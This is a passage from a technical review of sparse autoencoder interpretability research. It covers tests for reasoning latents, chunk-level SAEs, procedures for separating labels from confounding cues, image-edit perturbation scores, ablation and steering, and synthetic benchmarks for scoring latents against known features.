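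Activation after the insertion is also worth comparing with activation on real reasoning text. For one layer of Gemma 3 12B, the average activation was 417 on ordinary text, 550 after the insertion and 558 on reasoning text, so inserting three or four tokens closed almost the whole gap. The medians were 26, 69 and 144, so by that measure the insertion closed only about a third of the gap. A few very active latents probably dominate the averages.

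If the latent's activation increases after the insertion, the tokens are enough to raise it. The latent may still respond to other cues, because one that responds to both the word "wait" and real backtracking would also increase.

### Counterexamples and paraphrases

Ma and colleagues then examined up to 20 latents per configuration from the last row of the table, 248 in all. For each one, the language model Gemini 3 Pro read texts that activated the latent, proposed a pattern it might detect, and wrote two kinds of test. The first kind was text that fitted the pattern but contained no reasoning, and it counted as a false positive if the latent reached at least half of its highest activation on the original reasoning texts. The second kind was a paraphrase of a reasoning text that had activated the latent, and it counted as a false negative if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum.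 Gemini wrote five tests of each kind per round, for up to ten rounds, and stopped once it had three false positives and three false negatives.

None of the 248 latents qualified as a genuine reasoning latent, and Gemini classified 236 of them with high confidence as confounds. Another 117 latents from the three other models also failed to qualify.

One latent in Gemma 3 4B responded to sentences that state a purpose ("To reach..."), followed by "first" or "then", and then "need to" or "must". It fired on directions for tourists visiting a ruined temple. A second fired on instructions for packing china because it responded to words like "separately" and "individually". A third fired on a worked subtraction that began "Initially, I need to examine the provided numbers", but not on an impersonal version in which Jane starts with 7 stickers, gives away 4, and the difference is the answer.

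### Why sparsity could favor a stable cue

Ma and colleagues also offer a reason to expect this outcome. They describe the activation vector of a reasoning text as

$$\mathbf{h} = a\,\mathbf{v}_1 + b\,\mathbf{g}$$

Here $\mathbf{v}_1$ is the direction of a cue, such as "wait", that appears in every such text. The random vector $\mathbf{g}$ represents everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next. It has an average squared length of 1 and is spread evenly over $k-1$ other directions.

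They give the SAE a latent for every one of the $k$ directions, so it could rebuild $\mathbf{h}$ perfectly if activations cost nothing. With a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on the activations, the best activation for direction $i$ is

$$z_i = \operatorname{sign}(x_i)\,\max(|x_i| - \lambda/2,\; 0)$$

where $x_i$ is the amount of $\mathbf{h}$ in that direction. (This simplified version allows negative activations.) The penalty shortens every component by $\lambda/2$ and removes those that were smaller than that. The cue has its full strength $a$ in a single direction, so it loses only $\lambda/2$. The varied part has a typical size of $b/\sqrt{k-1}$ in each direction, and with enough directions nearly all of its components fall below the cut-off.

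With $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the shares of squared length that survive are:

| Directions in the varied part | Cue | Varied part |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 56% | 42% |
| 25 | 56% | 8% |
| 100 | 56% | 0.2% |

In general, the expected squared length that survives from the varied part is at most

$$b^2 \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

which shrinks exponentially as $k$ grows. SAEs that keep only the $K$ largest activations run into a similar limit, because $K$ latents can't cover a component spread over many more directions. Absorption, described earlier for first-letter latents, is a different problem. It requires one property to imply another, while here a single property takes many forms.

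Ma and colleagues use this argument to motivate their tests, not to describe how SAEs train. It assumes that the cue is the only thing all the reasoning texts share. The mathematics is the same whatever $\mathbf{v}_1$ stands for, so if the model had one stable direction for reasoning itself, the penalty would spare that direction too. The experiments were meant to test whether models have such a direction.

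### How far the reasoning result reaches

Ma and colleagues set a deliberately strict standard. A genuine reasoning latent has to activate reliably on reasoning and much less on other text, stay inactive on text that only contains phrases typical of reasoning, and remain active when the reasoning is paraphrased. A latent that responds to a cue but is also somewhat sensitive to reasoning fails this standard, and they acknowledge that such mixed latents may exist.

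The search for counterexamples is also a very hard test to pass, because it can make fifty attempts of each kind against one latent and needs three successes. A successful search shows that exceptions exist but doesn't measure how common they are, so a latent with a precision and recall of 0.95 on ordinary data might well fail. Ma and colleagues did not run the search on latents with an undisputed meaning, such as Arabic script, so nobody knows how many of those would pass.

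The latents weren't close matches, either. For one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the 100 candidates had an average AUC of 0.67, meaning that a random reasoning text activated a typical candidate more strongly than a random ordinary text only about two-thirds of the time. The study is strong evidence against calling a latent a "reasoning feature" just because its average activation differs between two collections. It provides less evidence about latents that match a label closely, such as one with an F1 of 0.95, because it found none to test. The texts were also only 64 tokens long, enough to include a phrase like "First, I need to" but too short for much reasoning.

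Whether some of the examples are false positives depends on what counts as reasoning. Directions for crossing a jungle and a river to reach a temple arrange steps toward a goal, which other researchers would label as planning. This tourist example is therefore weaker evidence than the packing example, where replacing one or two words might stop the latent from activating.

Finally, a model may spread information about reasoning over many latents, as chess models do with the position of a piece. Ma and colleagues leave this possibility open. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) explores it by training an SAE on whole reasoning steps, then using labels to train a small network to predict properties of a step, such as whether it is correct, from all of the step's latents. If the network succeeded, that would show that the latents jointly carry the information,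 but it wouldn't identify any one of them as a detector.

### Latents for longer passages

An SAE that works on one token at a time is likely to learn cues, because a cue is often a single token. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on longer chunks of text. Their Mean-Chunk version averages the activation vectors over 32 to 512 tokens and learns to reconstruct the average. They compared it with two token-level designs, BatchTopK and Temporal (which encourages neighboring tokens to share latents), on the same model and data. Each SAE had 65,536 latents.

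The researchers tested five kinds of reasoning, including planning and backtracking. For each kind, a language model wrote 500 passages. They used 400 to choose one latent per SAE and kept 100 for testing. They set each latent's threshold so that it fired on at most 5% of 208 ordinary documents. With the latents and thresholds fixed, they had the language model write two new versions of every test passage: a cue-free version that kept the reasoning but used none of its typical words, and a cue-only version that kept the topic and the words but dropped the reasoning. For example, "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" is backtracking without the word "wait", while "Please wait by the entrance" uses the word without backtracking.

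The two versions give two rates:

$$\text{cue-free recall} = \frac{\text{cue-free passages on which the latent fires}}{\text{all cue-free passages}}$$

$$\text{cue-only rejection} = \frac{\text{cue-only passages on which the latent stays silent}}{\text{all cue-only passages}}$$

For backtracking, the Mean-Chunk latent had a cue-free recall of 66%, while both token-level latents had a recall below 5%. The threshold allowed latents to fire on up to 5% of ordinary documents, so the token-level latents had essentially stopped detecting backtracking. Yet the Temporal SAE had the best average recall on the original passages, so anyone comparing the SAEs on those passages alone would have preferred it.

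Wang and colleagues also average the two rates over all five kinds of reasoning. A latent that never fires gets 50% on this measure, because its recall is 0% and its rejection rate is 100%. BatchTopK got 46.6% and Temporal got 25.9%, so the Temporal latents must have fired on at least 48% of the cue-only passages. Three versions of a related chunk-level design got between 59% and 64%, which is better than never firing but far from reliable.

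The test was harder for the token-level latents because the researchers built it around those latents' trigger words, removing them from the cue-free passages and putting them into the cue-only ones. They didn't identify the Mean-Chunk latent's triggers and do the same with those. Its 66% therefore shows that it doesn't need the words the other latents relied on, but some different cue could still be responsible. The cue-only passages rule out the most obvious candidate, the topic, to the extent that the latent doesn't activate on them. A language model wrote the 100 passages behind this result, and a sample of that size gives a margin of error of about 9 percentage points.

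Even so, this shows that an SAE latent can follow something other than verbal cues. It doesn't contradict Ma and colleagues' results, which concern token-level SAEs, and a latent that misses a third of the cue-free passages wouldn't meet their standard anyway.

### A procedure for testing rival cues

These studies suggest a procedure that works for any matched latent:

1. List the rival cues. Read the tokens on which the latent is most active, and check whether labeled items differ from the others in length, format, source or author.
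2. Score each cue against the label as if it were a latent.
3. Fix the latent and its threshold.
4. Collect items that have the label but not the cue, and items that have the cue but not the label. Add items with both and with neither.
5. Compute precision and recall separately among the items without the cue and among those with it.

The second step takes almost no compute because it needs no SAE. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (Nagilla, Manta and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,000 solutions that had earned a language model a high score in training with 1,000 that had earned a low one. Some latents of an SAE trained on these solutions separated the two groups cleanly. That separation may not reflect good reasoning, because 99% of the high-scoring solutions put their final answer in a box, compared with 69% of the others. The box alone has an AUC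 of 0.65, and adding length and whether the reasoning section was properly closed raised this to 0.70.

Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the latents mostly reflect whether a solution is complete, but their figures support a weaker claim. The 0.70 has a margin of 0.20 either way. A classifier given the full text scored 0.84, and it still scored 0.83 without digits and answer formatting, so other differences in wording must also separate the groups. Each of these would need its own test.

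The last step separates explanations that look the same in the original data. Suppose there are equal numbers of items with both label and cue, with only one of them, and with neither. Four kinds of latent would score as follows:

| Latent fires on | Precision, no cue | Recall, no cue | Precision, with cue | Recall, with cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the label | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| the cue | undefined | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
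| either one | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| both together | undefined | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If the label and cue always coincide, all four latents have an F1 of 1. Telling them apart requires both recall on examples without the cue and precision on examples with it. The precision of 0.5 depends on the equal group sizes, so a report should also give the share of each group on which the latent fires. Readers can use those shares to calculate the precision for a collection with other proportions.

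Natural exceptions are the best test items, but there may be very few. If a latent fires on none of ten cue-free items, its true recall could still be as high as 26%. Rewriting items to remove the cue provides more, but a paraphrase also changes length, tone and sentence structure, which can confound the result. A second paraphrase that keeps the cue is a useful control. If the latent stops firing on both versions, the missing cue isn't the reason. Whoever writes the items should not see the latent's activations, because a search for failures can't give an unbiased estimate of recall. Image edits can sometimes change a single attribute and leave the rest of the picture unchanged.

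### The author latents as a thought experiment

Nobody has run this procedure on the newsgroup latents, but it is easy to plan for the one that fired on every post by Gordon Banks. The label is "written by Banks", and the main alternative is that the latent responds to the quotation in his signature. The presence of the quotation predicts his posts with a precision and recall of about 1, so the latent's perfect match with the label is not evidence that it responds to authorship rather than to the quotation.

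Every post by Banks in the collection contains the quotation, so posts without it have to be created by editing. One would delete the quotation from each of his posts and run the trained latent again, without retraining CorEx. As a control, one would delete the same number of other words from the original posts.

To get posts with the cue but not the label, one could turn off the filter that removes quoted text, which would restore the copies of the signature in replies to Banks. If there were too few of these posts, one could paste the quotation into posts by other people, anywhere in the text, since CorEx ignores word order.

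Since Ver Steeg and Galstyan attribute the match to the signature, the latent would most likely not fire on the edited posts but would fire on the replies. If it still fired on, say, half of the edited posts, the next explanation to test would be that it responds to the subjects he wrote about, which would require other people's posts on the same subjects.

"Banks's signature" would then be a more accurate name than "Banks". The latent would still identify his posts in this collection perfectly, but it would miss anything he wrote from an account without the quotation.

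## Changing one attribute at a time, and testing whether the model uses the latent

Editing Gordon Banks's posts would show whether his latent depends on the signature. Klotz and colleagues ran a similar experiment on photographs. They changed one attribute, such as the pattern on a bird's breast, and checked whether the latents that had been matched with that attribute switched on or off.

Such a test shows what makes a latent fire, but not whether the model uses the latent. A latent can follow an attribute perfectly without affecting the model's output. To check for an effect, researchers have to change the latent itself and observe the output.

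### Image pairs that differ in one attribute

Klotz and colleagues used two photograph collections. CUB has pictures of birds labeled for 312 attributes, such as bill shape and leg color, and COCO has everyday scenes labeled for 80 kinds of object. They passed the pictures through CLIP and through DINOv2, an image model trained without captions. From each model's final layer, they kept one embedding per picture, a list of numbers that summarizes the picture.

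They then trained four types of SAE on these embeddings, each in sizes of 128, 256, 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 latents. TopK keeps the 32 largest activations for each picture, BatchTopK keeps an average of 32 per picture across a batch, and Matryoshka learns nested dictionaries. JumpReLU doesn't fix the number of activations and learns a threshold for each latent. The researchers used the original photographs to match labels with single latents or with groups of up to three found by matching pursuit.

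The image-editing model Flux2 made the edited versions. For each bird, it received the original picture and a reference picture with the desired attribute. It then had to make a change, such as turning a solid breast into a spotted one, without altering the bird's identity, pose or background. Each bird edit therefore adds one attribute and removes another. In the scenes, Flux2 only removed objects, because added objects tend to look out of place.

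The final sets contain 2,933 pairs of bird pictures covering 43 attributes and 2,534 pairs of scenes covering 79 kinds of object. The scenes were hard to edit. People checked 3,992 of the 9,000 candidate scene pairs and rejected more than a third of those they checked, often because the edit had left part of the object in the picture.

### The perturbation score

Let $g$ be 1 if at least one latent in a matched group fires on a picture, and 0 otherwise. The response to an edit is

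$$\delta = g(\text{edited picture}) - g(\text{original picture})$$

It is 1 if the edit switches the group on, −1 if it switches the group off, and 0 if nothing changes. Klotz and colleagues average the responses of the groups for the added attributes to get $\Delta_{\text{add}}$, and those of the groups for the removed attributes to get $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$. Their score, which they call the TAPAScore, is the difference:

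$$\text{perturbation score} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

Here are four invented edits from a solid breast to a spotted one:

| Pair | "Spotted" group | Response | "Solid" group | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off → on | +1 | on → off | −1 |
| 2 | off → on | +1 | on → on | 0 |
| 3 | off → off | 0 | on → off | −1 |
| 4 | on → on | 0 | off → on | +1 |
| Average | | +0.50 | | −0.25 |

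The perturbation score is 0.50 − (−0.25) = 0.75. The maximum is 2 for birds but 1 for scenes, where $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is set to 0, so scores for the two collections aren't directly comparable.

$\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the group's firing rate on pictures with the attribute minus its firing rate on the same pictures without it. A group that always fires or never fires therefore scores 0, and one that turns on and off at random scores 0 on average. Unlike F1, $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ doesn't depend on how rare the attribute is, so the two scores can disagree even without a confound, for instance if a group has many false positives on a rare label.

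The test is most useful when a latent responds to something that accompanies the label. For the label "sports ball", the four pictures that most strongly activated one matched latent were all related to tennis, but one had no visible ball. If the latent detects tennis, it will keep firing after Flux2 removes the ball, so its response to the edit will be 0 even if its F1 is high.

A latent can pass an edit test even if its name is too narrow. The group matched with "orange upperparts" responded most strongly to orange birds, but on three of the top four the orange was on the underside. This group would probably switch on if someone edited a gray bird to have an orange back. Only an edit to the underside would show that "orange" is the better name.

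### Results for trained, untrained and random latents

Klotz and colleagues first checked whether their scores could tell a trained SAE from an untrained one and from random activations. Match scores fell clearly in both comparisons, and the perturbation score fell to nearly zero. Three measures from earlier work did less well:

| Measure | What it assesses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MonoSemanticity score | Whether the pictures that activate a latent resemble one another | Hardly changed |
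| Feature Monosemanticity Score | How well a predictor can relate latents to attributes | Hardly changed for birds, but fell for scenes |
| CKNNA | Whether pictures with similar embeddings still have similar latents | Fell for random activations, but was higher for the untrained SAE than for trained ones |

The result for CKNNA makes sense, since an untrained encoder can preserve which pictures are similar without having any meaningful latents. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the two monosemanticity scores, which other researchers designed for individual latents. Klotz and colleagues averaged these scores over the whole SAE and acknowledge that this isn't the scores' intended use.

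### Larger dictionaries often followed the edits less well

Klotz and colleagues then compared dictionary sizes, subtracting the match score of an untrained SAE of the same size. For groups of latents on CLIP embeddings, the results were as follows:

| SAE type | Birds, match | Birds, perturbation | Scenes, match | Scenes, perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | Best at 512 latents | Similar pattern to match | Rises, then levels off | Declines in large dictionaries |
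| Matryoshka | Best at 256 | Similar pattern to match | Rises, then levels off | Best at 2,048, but low overall |
| TopK | Best at 2,048 | Peaks early, then falls sharply | Rises, then levels off | Declines in large dictionaries |
| JumpReLU | Best at 4,096 | Fluctuates around one level | Rises, then levels off | Declines only at 4,096 |

The results for TopK on birds show most clearly that the match score can mislead. The dictionary with the best score had 2,048 latents, but the matched groups in much smaller dictionaries followed the edits far better.

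The pattern was weaker with DINOv2. Perturbation scores for scenes declined only mildly in the largest dictionaries. For birds, BatchTopK stayed fairly stable and Matryoshka did best with the most latents. The effect therefore depends on the image model as well as the SAE.

Larger dictionaries may follow the edits less well because their latents are more specialized, though the study doesn't establish this. Suppose three species have spotted breasts and a large dictionary has one latent for each species. Together the three latents match "spotted breast" perfectly on ordinary photographs. If Flux2 paints spots on a fourth species, none of the three latents fires. A small dictionary, with no room for a latent per species, may have to use one latent for the spots themselves. Overfitting may also contribute, since the reconstruction error of BatchTopK and Matryoshka on new bird pictures rose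 with dictionary size.

Across all combinations of SAE type and dictionary size, match and perturbation scores were positively correlated for birds, most strongly for groups chosen with $F_{0.5}$. For scenes, the correlation was close to zero for groups and negative for single latents. These correlations compare whole SAEs, so they don't show whether the best-matched latents within one SAE follow the edits better than its other latents.

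The scores also depended on how many latents were active. In TopK SAEs with 1,024 latents, Klotz and colleagues varied this number from 8 to 128 per picture. For birds, match scores were highest at 16 or 32. For scenes, they held steady up to 32 and then fell, and the perturbation score also peaked at 32.

How the groups were formed made a large difference. When the researchers grouped the ten latents with the highest individual F1 for each object in the scenes, a Matryoshka SAE with 256 latents got an adjusted match score of 0.08, compared with 0.34 when they used matching pursuit. With 2,048 latents, the scores were 0.16 and 0.40. A version of matching pursuit that accounts for the strength of each activation was competitive on scenes in small and medium dictionaries, but it barely beat an untrained SAE on birds, and its groups followed the edits less well in nearly every comparison.

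### What the edits leave uncertain

An edit should switch the groups for the changed attributes and leave the others alone. Klotz and colleagues measured how often the groups for untouched attributes switched in either direction, and found averages of 0.21 for birds and 0.12 for scenes, which they describe as low. But if the bird figure covers all 312 attributes, a single edit switches about 65 groups that should have stayed the same. Many of these switches may come from a few latents that belong to several groups, such as one latent for yellow that helps detect a yellow head, crown and throat. Random switches don't inflate the perturbation score much, because they largely cancel out, but they do mean the groups are less selective than the score alone suggests.

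Some of the edits are also faulty. For birds, people checked only the pairs that an automatic classifier had flagged. In a later blind review of 300 bird pairs, reviewers rejected 20.7% of the flagged pairs and 10.7% of the unflagged ones, so up to about a tenth of the pairs in the final set may still be faulty. The classifier's F1 fell from 0.58 on original pictures to 0.42 on edited ones for birds, and from 0.63 to 0.42 for scenes. A latent may fail to respond because the picture looks artificial or the edit was botched.

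Errors in the original labels can also lead the researchers to test the wrong latents. In CUB, for example, one bird has a clearly striped breast but no label for stripes.

Most importantly, the score tests only how latents respond to the input. When a TopK dictionary matches well but follows the edits badly, Klotz and colleagues conclude that its concepts aren't "causally valid". Their experiment can show that changing the picture changes a latent, but not that the latent affects anything else, because they didn't change the latents. They suggest doing that next, to see whether a classifier's predictions change.

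### Ablation and steering

*Ablation* removes a latent's contribution while the model is running. If latent $i$ has activation $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ and decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$, the model continues from

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

If removing a latent's contribution changes the output, the output depended on it. Chanin and colleagues used this test, called ablation, to show that the latent for "short" carried information about the letter S. If the output stays the same, the model may not use the latent, or another latent may be supplying the same information.

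Ablation can also test whether latents separate one property from another. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Removal Tasks* builds on a task called SHIFT, which measures how well removing selected latents reduces a classifier's reliance on a misleading cue. Its version uses a language model instead of people to judge which latents to remove.

*Steering* adds to a latent's contribution. A common version is

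$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \alpha\, m_i\, \mathbf{d}_i$$

where $m_i$ sets the scale, for instance the latent's highest activation, and $\alpha$ is the strength. If a latent for cake is involved in writing about cake, steering with it should make the model bring up cake. A large $\alpha$ can push the model into a state that no ordinary text produces, so an effect seen only at high strength says little about normal use.

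Many latents that detect something in the input are poor for steering. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, sampled 100 latents from each layer of two Gemma 2 models. They compared the tokens that activate each latent with the tokens its decoder direction promotes, then steered with the latent to see whether the promoted tokens became more likely. Latents in early layers mostly tracked the input, those in late layers mostly affected the output, and few did both.

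One latent in layer 8 fired on the word "primary". When Arad and colleagues steered with it strongly, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". They count this as failed steering because the text isn't meaningfully about the concept. But the model did respond to the latent as one would expect if it were a detector for "primary". A test that only looks for the label's own words in the output can therefore miss real use.

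Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, made a similar comparison for 65,536 latents of a CLIP SAE. A program gave each latent the best-fitting name from a list of 1,197 visual concepts and scored the fit. The researchers then fixed the latent at a set value while LLaVA, a language model that receives images through CLIP, described a blank white picture in one word. They measured how close the word was to the latent's name, and counted a score as high if it was above average:

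| | Weak steering | Strong steering |
|---|---|---|
| Poor fit with the name | 23,763 | 16,403 |
| Good fit with the name | 13,022 | 12,348 |

Of the latents with a good fit, 49% steered well, compared with 41% of the rest, so a good fit raises the odds only a little. If anything, the link should look stronger than it is, because a latent with the wrong name gets a low steering score even if it strongly affects the answer.

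### Explanations of neurons, tested in both ways

An earlier study, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023), combined the two kinds of test on single neurons. Researchers had already used GPT-4 to write and score short explanations for about 300,000 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older language model. The study sampled 300 neurons from the 0.6% whose explanations scored highest.

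Huang and colleagues tested each explanation on sentences that fitted it and on sentences that had activated the neuron. Recall was 0.64, precision was 0.50 and F1 was 0.56, as this report defines them (Huang and colleagues swap the names precision and recall). Explanations assigned to random neurons had an F1 of 0. One neuron that supposedly detected days of the week also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed the word "on", and it missed days that didn't follow "on".

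To test whether the model used the neurons, the researchers swapped activations between two prompts:

1. Run the model on "The year after 2000 is" and record a neuron's activation.
2. Run it on "The year after 2023 is", but replace the neuron's activation with the recorded one.
3. If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001 instead of 2024.

Swapping has an advantage over strong steering because it inserts a value that the neuron takes on ordinary text. Huang and colleagues applied it to sets of neurons in tasks about numbers, verbs, places and other subjects, with 256 pairs of prompts per task. Neurons chosen by their GPT-4 explanations did about as well as random ones on most tasks, but did better on numbers.

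Choosing neurons by a simple statistical match worked much better than choosing them by their explanations. The researchers looked for neurons that were active on the relevant words in the test prompts and inactive on others. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that matched best accounted for 80% of the effect. So a match can be a good guide to where a model keeps information it uses, at least for large sets of neurons close to the input. But Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing one neuron was enough, so their results don't support claims about what a single neuron does.

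### Interpretability and steering across 90 SAEs

In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked whether SAEs with more interpretable latents are also better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs, each with about 16,000 latents, across three language models, five designs and six sparsity levels.

For interpretability, a language model described a latent and then used the description to guess which of 14 short texts activated it. The score was the share of correct guesses. For steering, a language model rated the steered answers from 0 to 2 on whether they included the concept ($C$), followed the instruction ($I$) and read fluently ($F$). The steering score is the harmonic mean:

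$$\text{steering score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{I} + \frac{1}{F}}$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the score 0. Each SAE's scores are averages over 100 randomly chosen latents.

The researchers compared the two rankings with Kendall's $\tau$. Ignoring ties, this is the share of pairs of SAEs that both scores order the same way, minus the share they order differently. Kendall's $\tau$ was 0.298, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.42, so in a random pair of these SAEs, the more interpretable one is also better for steering about 65% of the time.

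Sparsity probably accounts for some of this. The correlation was 0.54 among SAEs with about 50 active latents per token but −0.05 among those with about 820. When the researchers compared only SAEs with the same sparsity, the correlation averaged 0.17, and its interval included zero. The interpretability score also depends on sparsity. Ten of the 14 texts were random samples, and a rarely active latent doesn't fire on most of those, so a judge that always guessed "inactive" would get about 70% right. The same strategy would do worse for latents that fire more often.

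Most latents steered the model poorly, with average scores between 0.13 and 0.17 out of 2. Wang, Hu and colleagues looked for better ones by amplifying each latent and measuring how much the probability of the model's most likely next token changed. Choosing latents with large changes raised the average scores to between 0.29 and 0.40. Part of the gain may be luck, since they tried several subsets for each SAE and kept the one that steered best.

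After this selection, the correlation with interpretability fell to 0.08, indistinguishable from zero. The researchers conclude that the gap between interpretability and usefulness widens among the most effective latents. However, they compared how well the selected latents steered with the average interpretability of the SAE's original sample. An SAE full of obscure latents can still contain a few clear ones that steer well. Testing whether clearer latents steer better would require comparing latents within the same SAE.

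This study also tested written descriptions rather than matches with known labels, so its evidence about matches is indirect. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) is more relevant because it examines latents chosen for their statistical agreement with a behavior. It finds that choosing the highest-scoring latents is not the best way to steer. Latents whose directions are similar to a linear probe's for the behavior often steer about equally well, perhaps because the SAE has split one property among them. Steering with one matched latent may then fail even though the model uses the property.

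### Latents that only describe a dataset

CorEx found its latents directly in DNA markers and newsgroup posts. No model produced this data, so there is no way to test whether a model uses the latent for Oceania. Setting that latent to zero would only change a column in a table, because there is no model output to observe.

If someone feeds CorEx latents into a classifier, as Gallagher and colleagues did, ablating one would show whether that classifier relies on it, but wouldn't show anything about the posts themselves. The claim that a latent matches Oceania is only about the markers, so it doesn't require testing whether a model uses the latent.

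Editing the input is still informative for such latents when the edit can separate the label from its cues, as with Banks's posts and his signature. Edits to the DNA data can't do this because the markers are the entire input, and changing them may switch the latent without changing where a person comes from.

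## Latents that match no label and labels that match no latent

Editing and steering tests start with a latent that matches a label, but most latents and many labels have no match. Swiss-Prot labels described fewer than 20% of Simon and Zou's protein latents, and the best chess latent for "a piece is pinned" had an F1 of only 0.33. A missing match may be due to a problem with the model, the SAE or the label, and a latent that matches no label may still detect something real.

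### Four explanations for a low score

If no latent scores well for a label, the model may not represent that information, several latents may share it, the SAE may have failed to recover it, or the label may not match the divisions in the data.

A linear probe on the model's activations tests whether the model holds the information a label describes. In an SAE with a ReLU, a latent fires when $\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b > 0$, so it is a linear classifier and can't beat the best linear classifier for the label. If a well-trained probe fails on held-out items, a latent is unlikely to succeed. In the chess study, probes did poorly on pins but almost perfectly on the positions of pieces, so missing information in the model probably explains part of the low scores for pins but not for piece positions. A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is absent, because the model could store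 it in a non-linear form, which a small neural network trained on the same activations can check for.

If the probe on the activations succeeds, the next step is to train probes on one latent, then a few, then all of them. If performance rises sharply with the first few latents, those latents share the information, perhaps through splitting or absorption. If the probe on all the latents still does clearly worse than the probe on the activations, the SAE has lost information.

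A label may match no latent because the SAE is too small. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested SAEs on artificial data with far more features than latents. Some tasks used features common enough for the SAE to have learned them, and others used rarer ones that it presumably had no room for. Low scores on the rarer features are expected and don't indicate a fault in the training. With a real model, the closest equivalent is to train a larger SAE and see whether a match appears.

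Chanin also allows for labels that cover several features, such as the first-letter label L, which has separate latents for "l" and "L". Some tasks therefore test whether either of two features is active, or both at once. To check for this in real data, researchers can divide the labeled items into narrower groups and score the latents against those groups on fresh items. Good matches would suggest that the label is too coarse, but they would also appear if the SAE had split a property that the model represents as a single feature. If a smaller dictionary has one latent for the whole label, splitting is the more likely explanation.

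Small differences between low scores may be noise. Chanin ran the one-latent probing test from *SAEBench* five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. The results varied enough that two single runs would have to differ by at least 0.035 in accuracy to count as reliably different. A version with 113 datasets instead of 5 reduced this threshold to 0.004.

### Scoring latents against known features

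In a real model nobody knows which features an SAE should have found, so researchers can diagnose a failure of the SAE only by elimination. *SynthSAEBench*, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso released in February 2026, avoids this by constructing the activations from 16,384 known features. Each feature is a direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ in a 768-dimensional space, and each activation vector is a sum of the active ones plus a constant:

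$$\mathbf{a} = \sum_{i=1}^{16{,}384} c_i\,\mathbf{d}_i + \mathbf{b}$$

The strength $c_i$ is zero unless feature $i$ is active, and on average 34 features are active at once. The most common feature is active with probability 0.4 and the rarest with probability 0.0005. About two-thirds of the features form 128 trees. A child feature can be active only if its parent is, and siblings are never active together, much as a dog can be a poodle or a golden retriever but not both.

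The researchers trained five types of SAE, each with 4,096 latents, because an SAE for a real model probably also has fewer latents than the model has features. They paired each latent $j$ with the feature whose direction was most similar to its decoder column $\mathbf{w}_j$:

$$i^*(j) = \arg\max_i \; |\mathbf{w}_j \cdot \mathbf{d}_i|$$

They then scored each latent as a detector of its paired feature and averaged precision, recall and F1 over all latents. Because they chose the pairs by direction rather than by F1, the F1 isn't the highest of many noisy scores. But a feature that no latent matches has no effect on the average. With 4,096 latents and 16,384 features, at least 12,288 features (75%) must go unmatched, so even a perfect average would describe at most a quarter of the features.

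Matryoshka SAEs did best, with a peak average F1 of about 0.88, which requires average precision and recall of at least 0.79 each. For the SAE types as a group, allowing more active latents per input raised recall and lowered precision, as in language models. Linear probes averaged 0.974, so the information was available. The comparison favors the probes somewhat, because they learned from the labels and had a threshold tuned for each feature.

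The failures had several sources:

- Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose their latents one at a time, reconstructed the activations best but had poor F1 scores. When the researchers made the feature directions overlap more, these SAEs explained more of the variance while their F1 fell. They were using accidental overlaps to rebuild the input.
- Stronger correlations between features improved reconstruction for most types but slightly lowered F1. Earlier work suggests that SAEs gain by mixing correlated features into one latent.
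- With only 15 active latents per input, many Matryoshka latents hardly ever fired.
- When the strength of each feature varied widely, F1 fell for every type, because a weak firing is hard to tell from the overlap of other features.

*Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, a later post by one of the benchmark's developers, describes using Anthropic's model Claude to search for better designs. The search raised F1 from 0.88 to 0.97, level with the probes. One of the changes added a correction step to the encoder, in which the SAE encodes the input, computes what its reconstruction is missing, and adjusts the activations. The average similarity between latents and true directions rose less, from 0.78 to 0.84, so a latent can fire on the right inputs even though its direction is somewhat wrong.

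The developer suspects the search tuned the design too closely to this one artificial model. On language models, the new encoder failed at its original setting, and milder settings gave no clear improvement.

*SynthSAEBench* shows that SAEs can miss features even when every feature is a direction, so a failure on a language model doesn't necessarily mean that the model stores information in some other way. The benchmark can't show how often that explanation applies, because real features may not be single directions, and nobody knows how many there are or how strongly they overlap. It also uses the true features as its labels, so it can't test what happens when human categories differ from the model's own. Chanin's combined labels add such mismatches, but only the kinds that someone thought to include.

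### Intruder tests

When a latent matches no label, researchers can instead test whether the items that activate it belong together. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) developed two such tests for topic models, partly because most collections have no standard list of correct topics.

The word intrusion test concerns what a topic means. A person sees the topic's five most probable words and one intruder, which is improbable in that topic but probable in another, and has to pick out the intruder. In the set "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", most people pick "apple". The score is the share of people who find the intruder, and guessing gives 1 in 6. The topic intrusion test concerns where a topic applies. A person sees a document's title and opening sentences with four topics, and has to pick the one that the model did not assign to the document.

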